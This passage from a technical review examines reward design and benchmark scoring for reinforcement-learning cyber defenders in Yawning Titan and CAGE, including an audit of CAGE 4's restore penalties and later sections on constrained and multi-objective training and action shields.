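The results were similar with DQN. Agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 1.12 compromised hosts, compared with 1.48 for sparse positive and 3.80 for dense negative. However, when the defender moved first, dense negative did best, at 0.77, compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two sparse rewards.

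### Why one sparse reward failed

The sparse negative reward deducts a point only when the attacker holds the entire network. A defender that keeps one of 50 hosts clean earns the same as one that keeps all 50 clean. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, defenders trained on this reward earned an average of 0.0 points while the attacker held an average of 9.3 hosts. Since zero is the maximum, further training could not improve their score. This is reward misspecification, and it shows that simplicity alone does not make a reward safe.

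Another weakness of rewards based on failure, according to Bates and colleagues, is that they provide less information as the defender improves, because failures become rarer. By contrast, a defender rewarded for a clean network receives the reward more often as it improves, which makes it easier to notice which actions interrupt the reward.

The three weakest rewards contain only penalties, so their negative sign might have caused their poor results. Bates and colleagues checked this in a ten-host network. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the agent received 0 for a clean network and −1 for any other. They also turned the dense negative reward into a positive one that gives 1 point per clean host. Neither change affects which policy is best over episodes of fixed length. The table shows compromised hosts when decoys were available.

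| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Varying order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The same, shifted to 0 and −1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Dense negative | 1.82 | 1.48 | 6.33 |
| Dense positive | 1.64 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

The shifted sparse reward did nearly as well as the original, and making the dense reward positive barely helped, so the reward's sign is not the main explanation.

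However, a further test with other shifts showed that the size of the reward values can matter a lot. The standard PPO program limits the combined size of its updates to the policy and to the network that predicts returns. If the predictions have to move far from zero, updates to the prediction network take up most of that limit and the policy hardly changes. The shifts stopped making much difference in most settings only after Bates and colleagues separated the two networks and retuned the training.

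### Was the dense reward wrong, or only hard to learn from?

The published results suggest that the dense rewards in Yawning Titan mostly failed because training did not optimise them. When the attacker moves first, a defender that restores the entry host on every step ends each step with a clean network. This policy earns the maximum under both the dense negative reward (0) and the sparse positive reward (100). Defenders trained on the sparse reward found it, while those trained on the dense reward averaged −493 points.

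The results for the complex dense reward are similar. Restoring a host on all 100 steps would lose 50 points, but the defenders trained on this reward lost hundreds. A hand-written rule would have scored higher than they did on the reward they were trained on, which usually indicates a failure to optimise. The dense negative reward is also the closest to the ground-truth score, since both count compromised hosts.

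This is an inference from the tables. Bates and colleagues put more weight on bias, arguing that dense rewards constrain defenders or steer them towards the wrong behaviour. That may well be true of CAGE 2, where the penalties change what is worth defending. Their Yawning Titan results are better evidence that a sparse reward is easier to learn from than that dense rewards bias the defender.

The size of the rewards may be one reason for the gap. In a network of 50 hosts, the dense negative reward can subtract 50 points in a single step, while a sparse one never subtracts more than 1, and the shift experiments showed that large predicted returns can stall PPO. The published tests do not include a dense reward scaled down to the same range. A natural candidate is the share of hosts that are clean, which other researchers have used as a reward in Yawning Titan. If it closed the gap, designers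 could keep the detail and use smaller numbers.

### When a clean network is hard to reach

The defender can learn from the sparse positive reward only if it finds a clean network often enough, and the order of play determines how often that happens. The table compares the average number of compromised hosts across all network sizes, using PPO.

| Reward | Attacker first, decoys | Defender first, decoys | Defender first, no decoys | Varying order, decoys |
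|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 0.27 | 5.11 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.11 | 4.50 |
| Dense negative | 4.13 | 2.98 | 3.10 | 11.75 |

Without decoys, and with the defender moving first, the sparse positive reward did worse than the dense one. The attacker moves last in each step, so the network can be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happens 10% of the time. If five hosts are compromised, restoring one per step only keeps pace with the attacker on nine steps out of ten, so the defender would need about 50 steps without a mistake to earn a single point. The dense reward reflects every host the defender recovers.

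Decoys solve the problem because they can stop an attack before it succeeds. Agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward also managed without decoys, although it is unclear why adding a penalty for losing the whole network helps so much.

Defenders trained on every reward did worst under the varying order. In the 50-host network with decoys, the attacker held an average of 18 hosts against defenders trained on the sparse positive-negative reward, 27 against those trained on sparse positive, and 32 against those trained on dense negative. The best defender from each sparse group limited the attacker to 0.94 hosts, while the best one trained on dense negative lost nearly 28. Training on a sparse reward can therefore produce a good policy, but it does not do so reliably.

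Real attackers do not take turns, so Bates and colleagues recommend varying the order of moves whenever researchers test a defender. A policy that looks optimal under a fixed order may depend on always moving last.

Network defence also suits sparse rewards better than many other tasks do, because each training episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. The defender starts in the state it is supposed to preserve and can earn points immediately. Bates and colleagues say that this may not hold in other safety-critical fields, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are always better.

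It may not hold on a large real network either. If each of 10,000 hosts independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised at any moment, the whole network is clean about once in 22,000 moments, so a reward for a completely clean network would almost never arrive. With 50 hosts at the same rate, the network would be clean 95% of the time. Hicks and colleagues, who also recommend sparse rewards, therefore say that the rewarded states should be feasible to reach. They suggest training on small networks and moving to larger ones in stages. Their advice relies on the work by Bates and colleagues, so it is not independent support.

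### A much smaller gap in MiniCAGE

The advantage of sparse rewards nearly disappears in MiniCAGE, which has subnets and more actions and so is more realistic than Yawning Titan's chain of hosts. The table shows the ground-truth scores for defenders trained with PPO.

| Trained on | Compromised hosts (95% interval) | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 (1.24–1.34) | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 (1.23–1.48) | 2.93 |
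| Stock CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 (1.31–1.51) | 2.02 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 (2.66–2.87) | 3.64 |

The average for the sparse positive reward is about 9% lower than for the stock reward. The two intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, since a rough calculation from the intervals gives about two standard errors. Even if it is real, it is small compared with the gap in Yawning Titan.

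The stock reward did better in the worst cases. In the worst 5% of results, the attacker held about 3.1 hosts against defenders trained on the sparse positive reward and 2.0 against those trained on the stock reward. With DQN, sparse positive again had the lower average (1.48 hosts versus 1.57) but the higher worst-5% figure (2.97 versus 2.32). A security team that cares most about avoiding a disaster could reasonably choose the stock reward on this evidence.

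These results don't fit the broadest claims for sparse rewards. In a summary for general readers, Bates and colleagues say that the simplest sparse rewards consistently produce lower-risk defenders and that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support the claim about size, but the only comparison for realism suggests the opposite. Bates and colleagues acknowledge the poor worst-case results in MiniCAGE elsewhere in the paper.

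### The cost of a perfect score

The ground-truth score counts compromised hosts but doesn't measure whether anyone can use the network. The table shows why this matters. It gives the average number of times Bates and colleagues' Yawning Titan defenders restored a host per 100-step episode, with decoys available.

| Trained on | Attacker first | Defender first | Varying order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100 | 0.63 | 59.07 |
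| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 32.71 | 73.52 |
| Dense negative | 88.40 | 59.84 | 89.40 |
| Complex dense negative | 81.29 | 41.07 | 80.71 |

When the attacker moved first, the defenders with the best possible score restored a host on every step of every episode. The attacker was idle on about ten of those steps, so some of the restores achieved nothing. Because the attacker always enters at the same place, a policy that restored the entry host 100 times would produce exactly these results. That policy would never need to detect an attack, and it would fail as soon as the attacker entered somewhere else.

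Bates and colleagues present sparing use of disruptive actions as a surprising benefit of sparse rewards. In Yawning Titan, this benefit appeared when the defender moved first or the order varied. Defenders trained on the sparse positive reward hardly restored anything when they had decoys and moved first. But when the attacker moved first, the standard order in both simulators, they restored more often than defenders trained on either dense reward.

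These tables imply that the ground-truth score is itself a proxy, though Bates and colleagues do not say so. Like the simplest rewards, it leaves out downtime. It also gives no credit for avoiding needless restores, so the comparison disadvantages rewards that penalise such restores. If a restore took a host offline for one full step, the defender with the perfect score in the two-host network would keep half the network offline at all times and still score 0.9.

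## Does a high benchmark score show that a network is well defended?

Unlike the ground-truth score, CAGE 4 accounts for downtime by simulating users on every host and lowering the defenders' reward when those users can't work. Constantly rebuilding machines should therefore no longer earn a good score. However, a November 2026 audit found that CAGE 4 scores also depend on orders that have no effect on the network, and that a defender with a respectable score can do very badly against a different attacker.

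### The CAGE 4 network and its reward

CAGE Challenge, the project behind the competitions, released CAGE 4 in February 2024. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has seven defended zones. Two deployed networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, and a headquarters has three more, for public access, administration and offices. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, where no defender can act, so it always keeps a foothold. Users occasionally let it in elsewhere by falling for a phishing email.

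In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), five defenders each protect one to three zones, and each zone has 4 to 16 hosts. A defender observes only its own zones, but all five receive the same reward. Each episode lasts 500 steps, and the layout changes between episodes.

In CAGE 4, restoring a host takes five time steps, removing a malicious process takes three, and analysing a host or placing a decoy takes two.

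The documented reward penalises three kinds of harm:

- **Lost work.** The team loses points when a user can't work because a host is unavailable. The project's CAGE Challenge documentation says this includes hosts that a defender is restoring.
- **Unreachable services.** A user's failed attempt to reach a degraded service costs 1 to 3 points. Penalties are higher in zones that are critical to the current mission.
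- **Attacker impacts.** Each time the attacker disrupts the critical operational service during a mission, the team loses 10 points.

Under these rules, the defenders lose points only when an intruder uses a host to cause one of these harms, not when the intruder is merely present on it. The reward also includes losses in the contractor's network, which no defender can prevent and which Singh and colleagues put at about 60 points on average.

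### Restores that cost a point but never happen

The audit, a preprint by Rice and colleagues, tested the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained policies are public. The first, KEEP, comes from *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* and represents the network as a graph. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the competition, but the code for the four entries above it has not been released. The second, H-MARL Expert by Singh and colleagues, uses a hand-written rule to decide whether to investigate or recover, and learned policies to choose the host and the exact action.

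Rice and colleagues used the same 100 random starting set-ups in each test condition, so they could compare the results episode by episode. They also reproduced both defenders' published scores to within a few points.

Their main finding concerns orders sent to a defender that is still carrying out an earlier action. The simulator handles them as follows.

1. At each step, the program that controls the team submits an action for each defender.
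2. The simulator checks whether that defender is still busy.
3. If the defender is free, the action starts. If it is busy, the simulator discards the order without putting it in a queue or reporting an error, and records the defender as sleeping.
4. The simulator then charges the team for the orders it received, including those it discarded. A restore costs one point, and no other defensive action has a charge.

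Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four restore orders to a busy defender. The defending team lost one point for each order, but the actions the defenders carried out stayed the same.

The benchmark's maintainers say that discarding the orders is intended. The documentation says that defenders should wait for an action to finish, but its reward tables do not list the penalty for restoring, and the standard observation does not show whether a defender is busy. A comment in the code describes the lost point as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. The team also loses points when a user can't work during a restore, so it can be penalised twice for the same interruption.

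In their workshop guidance, Hicks and colleagues recommend blocking invalid actions and ensuring that valid ones have effects the defender can observe. The simulator does neither for orders sent to a busy defender. Rice and colleagues propose rejecting such orders with an error, adding the busy state to the standard observation, and penalising only the restores that the simulator accepts.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added a check for the busy state. Rice and colleagues switched off these checks without retraining the defenders.

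| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Points lost | Extra restore charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |

H-MARL Expert took exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes, with or without the check. Its score more than doubled in size even though nothing on the network changed. KEEP's actions changed somewhat because removing the check altered the sequence of random choices, but the extra restore penalties again explain the drop in its score to within the margin of error.

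The reward formula penalises restore orders even when the simulator discards them. This is a clear mismatch with security intent, because the network's owners care about what happens to their machines. It affects any defender built on the standard observation unless the defender tracks how long its own actions take. For example, Castro and colleagues studied language models as defenders and grouped 499 actions from one episode by the reasons the model gave. Rice and colleagues point out that in one group of 101 actions, the model ordered an analysis while it was still placing a decoy. The simulator discards such orders but does not penalise them, because they are not restores.

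### What the score consists of

Penalties for restores make up much of the score even when defenders wait their turn. KEEP orders 77.46 restores per episode, and the penalties for them make up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, and the penalties make up 27.3% of its loss. Restore penalties account for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders' scores.

This breakdown doesn't explain why one defender restores more often. H-MARL Expert may find intruders sooner and so need fewer restores, and a defender trained with a different penalty for restoring would probably behave differently. But the gap in scores doesn't show that H-MARL Expert protects users much better, because harms to users and attacker impacts account for only about a fifth of it.

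Some of the remaining loss is outside the defenders' control. If the 60-point average for the contractor's network applies to these runs, H-MARL Expert loses about 97 of its 136 points to its own restores and to damage in that network, and about 39 to everything else.

Chance also affects the scores. KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities in its policy, and the official evaluation script does not fix those draws. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 starting set-ups, and its average score varied by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, 100 episodes are too few to tell which was better.

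Making KEEP always take its most likely action removes this randomness but lowers its score from −187 to −552. Nyberg and Johnson suggested the same change to stop their defender from occasionally turning on unnecessary defences, so a fix that makes sense for one policy can greatly lower another's score.

The score still distinguishes a working defence from no defence. A team that does nothing scores −6,593, and KEEP avoids about 97% of that loss. The score is much less informative for choosing between two reasonably good defenders.

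### A rule that recovers more and scores less

Rice and colleagues also combined KEEP with a hand-written rule that uses the simulator's true state to identify the hosts the attacker occupies. If a defender's zones contain such a host, the rule orders a restore. Otherwise, KEEP chooses the action. They tested one version that sends orders even when the defender is busy and another that waits until the defender is free. The figures for charged restores and for the score without the charge follow from the differences they report.

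| | KEEP alone | With the rule, busy state ignored | With the rule, orders wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −187 | −520 | −193 |
| Restores charged per episode | 77 | 442 | 114 |
| Score without the restore charge | −110 | −78 | −78 |
| Completed restores that hit a compromised host | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |

The version that ignores the busy state scored 332.97 points lower than KEEP and beat it in only one of the 100 episodes. But its restores hit compromised hosts more often, and without the penalty for restoring, it would have scored 31.4 points higher than KEEP. The rule sent about 402 orders per episode, and the defenders carried out about 74 of them.

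Both versions of the rule led to the same actions on the network. The 327-point difference in their scores comes entirely from penalties for discarded orders. When the rule waits, its score is too close to KEEP's to say which is better.

No real defender could use this rule, because it requires perfect knowledge of the attacker's position. But as a test of the score, it shows that a team can protect users better than KEEP and still rank far below it.

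The discarded orders can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about tactics. In tests against a stronger attacker, a hand-written defender that placed decoys scored 243.6 points lower than a similar one without decoys, which made decoys seem harmful. But the simulator had discarded most of the decoy orders and many restore orders. When all orders instead waited until a defender was free, the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

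### The same defender against a more damaging attacker

All these scores except those in the decoy test were measured against CAGE 4's standard attacker. Rice and colleagues also wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which uses the same actions but chooses them differently. It breaks into hosts and gains administrator access more quickly. It then spends most of its time disrupting services and often returns to hosts it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

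Tests with intermediate attackers show which of these changes mattered most. The "preference" in the table is the share of the weight that the attacker gives, when choosing its next host, to hosts where it already has administrator access.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| Wrecker's actions, next host chosen at random | −317 |
| Wrecker's actions, 16% preference | −539 |
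| Wrecker's actions, 32% preference | −773 |
| Wrecker's actions, 48% preference | −928 |
| Full Wrecker, 64% preference | −1,116 |

Most of the fall comes from the attacker returning to hosts it already controls. Singh and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert against an attacker that concentrates on impacts but lacks Wrecker's other changes, and the defender's loss grew by only about a third.

The score fell partly because the policy was not robust, meaning that it did not cope with conditions that differed from training. The reward formula did not change and heavily penalised the extra damage, but the policy did not prevent that damage. Wrecker is also a stronger opponent, so even a well-prepared defender would probably lose more points. But much better results are possible with the available actions. A rule that is given the attacker's exact locations and restores those hosts scored −275.

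The reward may also have contributed. During the tests with the standard attacker, an intruder was present on an average of 18.9% of the hosts KEEP was responsible for. The reward doesn't penalise this directly. An attacker that picks its next host at random uses the hosts it holds much less often than Wrecker does, so a defender trained against it has less reason to clear them promptly. This explanation fits the scores, but the audit did not test it by adding a penalty for compromised hosts and retraining.

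Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs. Its average score improved by only 26, 72 and 109 points and stayed below −1,000 in every run. Training against the new attacker was not enough to solve the problem, at least with the amount and method of training they used.

### How to inspect a learned defender

A mean score may not show how often a particular harm occurs. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning entry in an earlier CAGE competition averaged −8.09 points over 1,000 episodes against one attacker, and that, on average, the critical server was never compromised. The defender loses 10 points for each step with that server compromised, so the mean score alone is consistent with up to 809 such steps across the 1,000 episodes. Counting those steps directly would show whether the server was ever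 compromised.

The simulator has the information needed for such counts. Hicks and colleagues recommend recording which hosts the attacker reaches, how often and by what kind of attack, as well as what the defender does and where. Several checks can then help separate a wrong reward from other faults.

#### Count actions by type and place

The first check is to list every action the defender completes, the host it targets, and whether that host was compromised. The defender's orders should be counted separately, because the CAGE 4 simulator may discard them.

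KEEP performs 77.1 restores and 102.6 removes per episode. Of the restores, 45.6% hit a compromised host, compared with at most 24.1% of the removes. An intruder is present on 18.9% of the hosts KEEP defends, so its removes are only slightly better aimed than random choices. As with the CAGE 2 winner's many pointless removes, the reward does not penalise them.

If a defender often takes a disruptive action on healthy hosts and the reward formula doesn't penalise it, this suggests that the missing penalty is the cause. If the formula already penalises the action heavily, poor training or unreliable alerts become more likely explanations. A defender that protects low-value machines while the attacker holds a critical server may be responding to the wrong reward weights, particularly if moving its effort to the server would lower its return.

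#### Measure compromise and service loss separately

Singh and colleagues report several outcomes alongside the reward for four versions of their defender. The table shows some of these outcomes for the standard attacker. A recovery is either a restore or the removal of a malicious process.

| Defender | Clean hosts | Recoveries on clean hosts | Impacts per episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
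| Hand-written rule picks the task (H-MARL Expert) | 81% | 27% | 0.88 | −130 |
| Learned policy picks the task | 77% | 39% | 1.14 | −182 |
| One policy per defender, no separate tasks | 77% | 73% | 1.54 | −180 |
| All task policies learned at once | 85% | 63% | 1.93 | −256 |

The defender with the worst score kept the most hosts clean but also suffered the most impacts. An owner who cares mainly about operations might agree with that ranking, but one who fears data theft might not. The two defenders in the middle have almost the same score and the same share of clean hosts, but one uses nearly three-quarters of its recoveries on machines that don't need them.

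The reward function is probably wrong if the agent's reward rises during training while an outcome the network's owners care about becomes unacceptable. To detect this, researchers should measure users' lost work, failed connections, compromised hosts and impacts throughout training, and report the worst 5% of episodes as well as the average.

The definition of a correct restore can change the result considerably. Under the audit's main definition, a restore is correct if the attacker was on the host just before the restore finished, and KEEP's accuracy is 45.6%. Its accuracy rises to 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever the host has raised an alert since its last recovery. Rice and colleagues at first made the mistake of checking each host after the restore had finished, so every successful restore looked unnecessary.

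#### Rescore the defender under other rewards

Researchers can rescore recorded episodes with a different formula without further training. Rescoring showed that CAGE 2 defenders with nearly identical scores could defend the network in very different ways. In CAGE 4, it can also show how much a ranking depends on the penalty for a restore.

When the rule waits for free defenders, the team makes 36.9 more restores per episode than KEEP alone and avoids 31.4 points of other losses. If each restore costs c points, its advantage over KEEP is

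31.4 − 36.9 × c.

With CAGE 4's penalty of 1 point, the team with the rule is 5.5 points behind, but it would be ahead with any penalty below about 0.85. Given the audit's margin of error for the 31.4 points, the break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 1.25. An owner who thinks the penalties for users' lost work already cover downtime would set this penalty to zero and prefer the team with the rule.

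If the ranking of defenders changes within the range of scoring weights that the network's owners consider reasonable, the benchmark can't show which defender is better for them. The reward looks more clearly wrong if the highest-scoring defender ranks last under every formula the owners would accept.

This check requires a full count of restores. The audit found one 2026 system, HC-MARL, whose reported score was −146.2, while a separate table listed 232.5 restores per episode. At one point each, those restores alone would subtract more than the entire reported loss. Either the score excludes the restore penalty or the scored runs had far fewer restores.

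#### Vary one price and retrain

Rescoring keeps the defender's behaviour fixed, so it can't show what the defender would have learned under another reward. Bates and colleagues answered that question for whole reward functions. To isolate the effect of one suspected error, a researcher would change a single penalty and keep everything else the same, for example by training CAGE 4 defenders with penalties of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 points for the restore action.

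If defenders trained with a higher penalty for restoring hosts stop restoring healthy ones and protect users just as well, the original penalty was probably too low. If a lower penalty leads them to clear more intruders and users lose less work overall, the original was probably too high. If changing the penalty barely affects their behaviour, the cause is more likely to be the training method or what the defenders can observe.

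Each restore penalty value needs several training runs. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch three times with a partly repaired version of its published training program, the final scores were −190, −219 and −317. That spread is larger than KEEP's total penalty for restores, so a single run per penalty value could easily give the wrong answer.

The runs also need to be long enough. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP with and without its busy check in four matched pairs. The version without the check led in every pair after 100 updates but trailed in every pair from 200 updates onwards. The check affects both the penalties a defender receives and how training assigns rewards to actions, so this experiment doesn't show which effect caused the difference.

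#### Change the attacker

Hicks and colleagues recommend testing defenders against attackers that behave unpredictably, switch strategies or adapt. A defender's score may fall sharply because it never learned to handle such an attacker, so the fall alone doesn't show that the reward is wrong. The next step is to train a new defender against the same attacker with the original reward. If the new defender protects the network well, the first one's training was probably too narrow. If it earns a high return but users still lack services or intruders remain on important hosts, the reward is the more likely cause.

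An improved score can be misleading too. H-MARL Expert scored −100 against a stealthier attacker, better than its −130 against the standard one. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the extra time the stealthy attacker spends scanning before it breaks in. However, the defender would also lose few points under this reward if an intruder read files without disrupting anyone. If the score improves while the attacker holds just as many hosts for just as long, the reward omits a harm that most owners would want to prevent.

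## Can limits or several objectives do what a single reward cannot?

In CAGE 4, the choice between two defenders depended on whether the penalty for a restore should be above or below about 0.85 points. Few network owners could say which. They are more likely to know how much downtime they can tolerate in a day, or which machines must never go offline. Several methods let a designer use that knowledge without first turning it into a fixed number of points.

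### A cap on downtime

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the reward separate from a cost that the owners want to limit. For a network, the reward could measure security and the cost could measure downtime. Training then looks for the policy with

the highest J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the average security return, J_C(π) is the average total cost, and d is the cap. The usual approach, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, combines the two in a formula called the Lagrangian:

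L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is never negative. Training improves the policy while λ stays fixed, then measures the policy's cost and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

where η is a step size. While λ is fixed, the defender simply loses λ points for each unit of downtime, so λ acts as a price. The price rises while downtime exceeds the cap and falls when downtime is below it.

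Suppose the owners allow 2 host-hours of downtime a day (one host-hour is one host offline for an hour) and the current policy causes 5. The penalty per host-hour starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1. Each update adds 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3 points, so if downtime stays at 5, the penalty after three updates is 0.9 points per host-hour.

Suppose that a precautionary restore takes a host offline for an hour and prevents an average security loss of 0.75 points. The restore is worthwhile when the penalty per host-hour is 0.6 points but not when it is 0.9, so training starts to discourage it after the third update. If downtime then drops to 1 host-hour a day, each update lowers the penalty by 0.1, and the restore is worthwhile again after two updates. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have had to guess the right value in advance. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure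 Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026), which applies the method to computing tasks in vehicles, also points out that a fixed penalty can't adapt when a policy keeps breaking a long-term limit.

The owners still have to choose the cap and decide what counts towards it. A cap on the number of restores, for example, treats a spare laptop and a factory server alike. If the capped total is discounted, as rewards are, downtime late in a long episode counts for little. Hicks and colleagues advise writing down operational requirements and success criteria before modelling the problem.

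A cap on the average also permits rare disasters. A defender that causes 1 host-hour of downtime a day for 99 days and 100 host-hours on the hundredth day averages 1.99 a day, which is within the cap of 2. If the owners could not survive an outage that large, they also need a limit on downtime in the worst case.

### Caps in CAGE 4

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) tested caps on the five-defender team in CAGE 4. Each 500-step episode allowed at most 50 restores, 20 firewall changes, and 10 restores with no alert in view. Silva chose these as test values and says a real security team would need its own.

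The constrained defenders were trained with a separate penalty weight for each cap. A hard guard also blocked any action that would add to a capped quantity once it had reached its limit. The table shows results from three runs of each of the main methods.

| Defender | Mean return | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
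| Trained on reward alone | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| Trained with caps | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Trained with caps and extra components | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

Silva updated the restore penalty with a step size of 0.01. A team that orders 355 restores exceeds the cap by 305, so one update adds about 3 points to the penalty for each restore, in addition to CAGE 4's existing 1-point penalty. The simpler constrained defender exceeded the restore cap in only two of 600 episodes. It also stayed within the cap in all 120 test episodes on new network layouts.

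However, the trained defender's return was slightly lower than that of doing nothing, which meets every cap automatically. The experiment therefore shows that training can enforce a limit, but not that the defender protects the network well. Silva argues that losing some return is necessary to get a defender that a security team could deploy.

The cap probably doesn't require giving up so much return. In the audit by Rice and colleagues, H-MARL Expert had no cap, ordered an average of 37.2 restores per episode and scored −136. Doing nothing scored about the same in the two studies, so their reward scales seem comparable. Silva's defenders trained for only 200 episodes per run, which is a likely reason for their low returns.

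The count of 355 restores may also be too high. Silva's counter adds one for every restore order, including any that CAGE 4 discards because the defender is busy.

A limit on the average can still be exceeded in individual episodes. The defender with extra components averaged 48.2 restores, just under the cap, but exceeded the cap in nearly one episode in seven. Silva notes that the Lagrangian controls the expected number of restores, not the probability of exceeding the cap. The guard doesn't fully prevent these overruns because the program updates the remaining allowance only after all five defenders have acted. If one restore is left, each of them can still order one. Silva did not test the guard and the Lagrangian penalties separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

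In a further test of 100 episodes, Silva added a learned model that predicts whether an episode will exceed a cap and uses the prediction to screen the defender's actions. The defenders stayed within the restore cap in 95% of episodes and within the cap of 20 firewall changes in 69%, yet they averaged 105.2 firewall changes per episode. The other 31% of episodes must have averaged at least about 295 changes each.

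### Separate scores for security and availability

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the defender a separate return for each goal. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy improves one return without lowering another. Training produces a range of such policies, and people choose one after seeing what each achieves.

One way to find them is to train a defender on a weighted sum of the returns, then repeat with different weights. This method can miss part of the front. Suppose three policies are available, each scored from 0 to 10 on each goal.

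| Policy | Security | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Lock down the network | 9 | 1 |
| Respond selectively | 4 | 4 |
| Rarely intervene | 1 | 9 |

None of these three policies beats another on both goals, so all three are on the Pareto front. If security has weight w and availability has weight 1 − w, locking down scores 1 + 8w, rarely intervening scores 9 − 8w, and responding selectively always scores 4. For any w, at least one of the first two scores 5 or more, so a weighted sum never selects the policy of responding selectively.

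Chebyshev weighting avoids this by ranking policies by their largest shortfall from an ideal result on any one goal. With equal weights and an ideal of 9 on both goals, the largest shortfall is 8 for each extreme policy and 5 for the selective one, so the selective policy ranks first.

Missing the selective policy matters only if the owners care about more than long-run averages. A defender that tosses a coin each morning between locking down and rarely intervening averages 5 on both goals, which beats the selective policy's 4. But users would be almost completely shut out on about half of all days. The penalty weight in constrained learning has the same limitation, because at any fixed weight the defender is again maximising a weighted sum.

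#### A trial on an enlarged CAGE 2 network

O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, tested the approach on a version of CAGE 2 with nine workstations and six enterprise servers. The attacker was Meander, and each episode lasted 512 steps. One of the two returns was the usual CAGE 2 reward, and the other measured user access by counting the ports (connection points for services) that a simulated user could reach on a randomly chosen machine. Restoring a machine closes the ports of any extra services the defender has started there.

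They trained 11 defenders with a multi-objective version of PPO, changing the weights in steps of 0.1, and tested each over 1,000 episodes. The table shows the two extremes and one policy from the middle of the range.

| Weight on defence / user access | Defence return | User-access return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 / 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Moving from the first policy to the second gains about 5.2 access points for every defence point lost, but moving from the second to the third gains only 0.2. An owner who sees these figures can judge when more access is no longer worth the risk, which is much easier than deciding before training how many access points a defence point is worth.

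The 11 policies only approximate the front. Two of them did worse than another policy on both returns, so either training or chance kept them from reaching the best available trade-off. Chebyshev weighting produced a few slightly better policies but also bunched more policies at the extremes.

O'Driscoll and colleagues also switched between two trained policies halfway through an episode, and the defender's priorities changed as intended. A security team could use this to favour access on a normal day and defence during an incident.

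Each policy took about 4 hours to train, so training one for each of the 11 sets of weights took 44 hours. With three objectives and the same spacing, there would be 66 sets, which would take 11 days. To avoid training so many policies, O'Driscoll and colleagues tried a Pareto-conditioned network, a single policy that takes the desired returns as an input. After 48 hours of training, it produced much the same results whichever trade-off they requested. They suggest that the method couldn't distinguish good actions from good luck in such a random environment.

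Separating the objectives doesn't ensure that either one is measured well. In this experiment, the defender can start additional services, whose open ports count towards user access, so it could raise the access return by opening ports that nobody needs. A goal that has no return of its own, such as preserving evidence, doesn't affect which policies are on the front.

### Actions the defender cannot take

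Some limits should hold on every step. A hospital, for example, might forbid its defender from ever isolating the server that holds patient records. A designer can enforce this with an action mask, which removes forbidden actions before the defender chooses. A shield is more general. It checks each proposed action and can reject or change it before it reaches the network (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training should then credit the outcome to the action carried out, not the one proposed.

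Overriding unsafe actions can give guarantees that penalising them cannot. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), which studies control tasks rather than networks, agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty still had violation rates of 7.95% on a simulated pendulum and 35.40% on a simulated quadrotor. A system that overrode unsafe actions had no violations, by design. But a filter that checks one action at a time can't directly enforce a limit on a long-run average, because no single action breaks it.

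Experiments with action masks in cyber defence have mostly aimed to make training more efficient. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) masks invalid actions in a simulator for industrial systems and reports a higher average return, but leaves safety-based masks to future work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a safety mask at every training step, but in small grid worlds rather than in cyber defence.

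Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, built a shield for a simulated network of five hosts. Their safety rule has two parts:

- The database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed at the same time.
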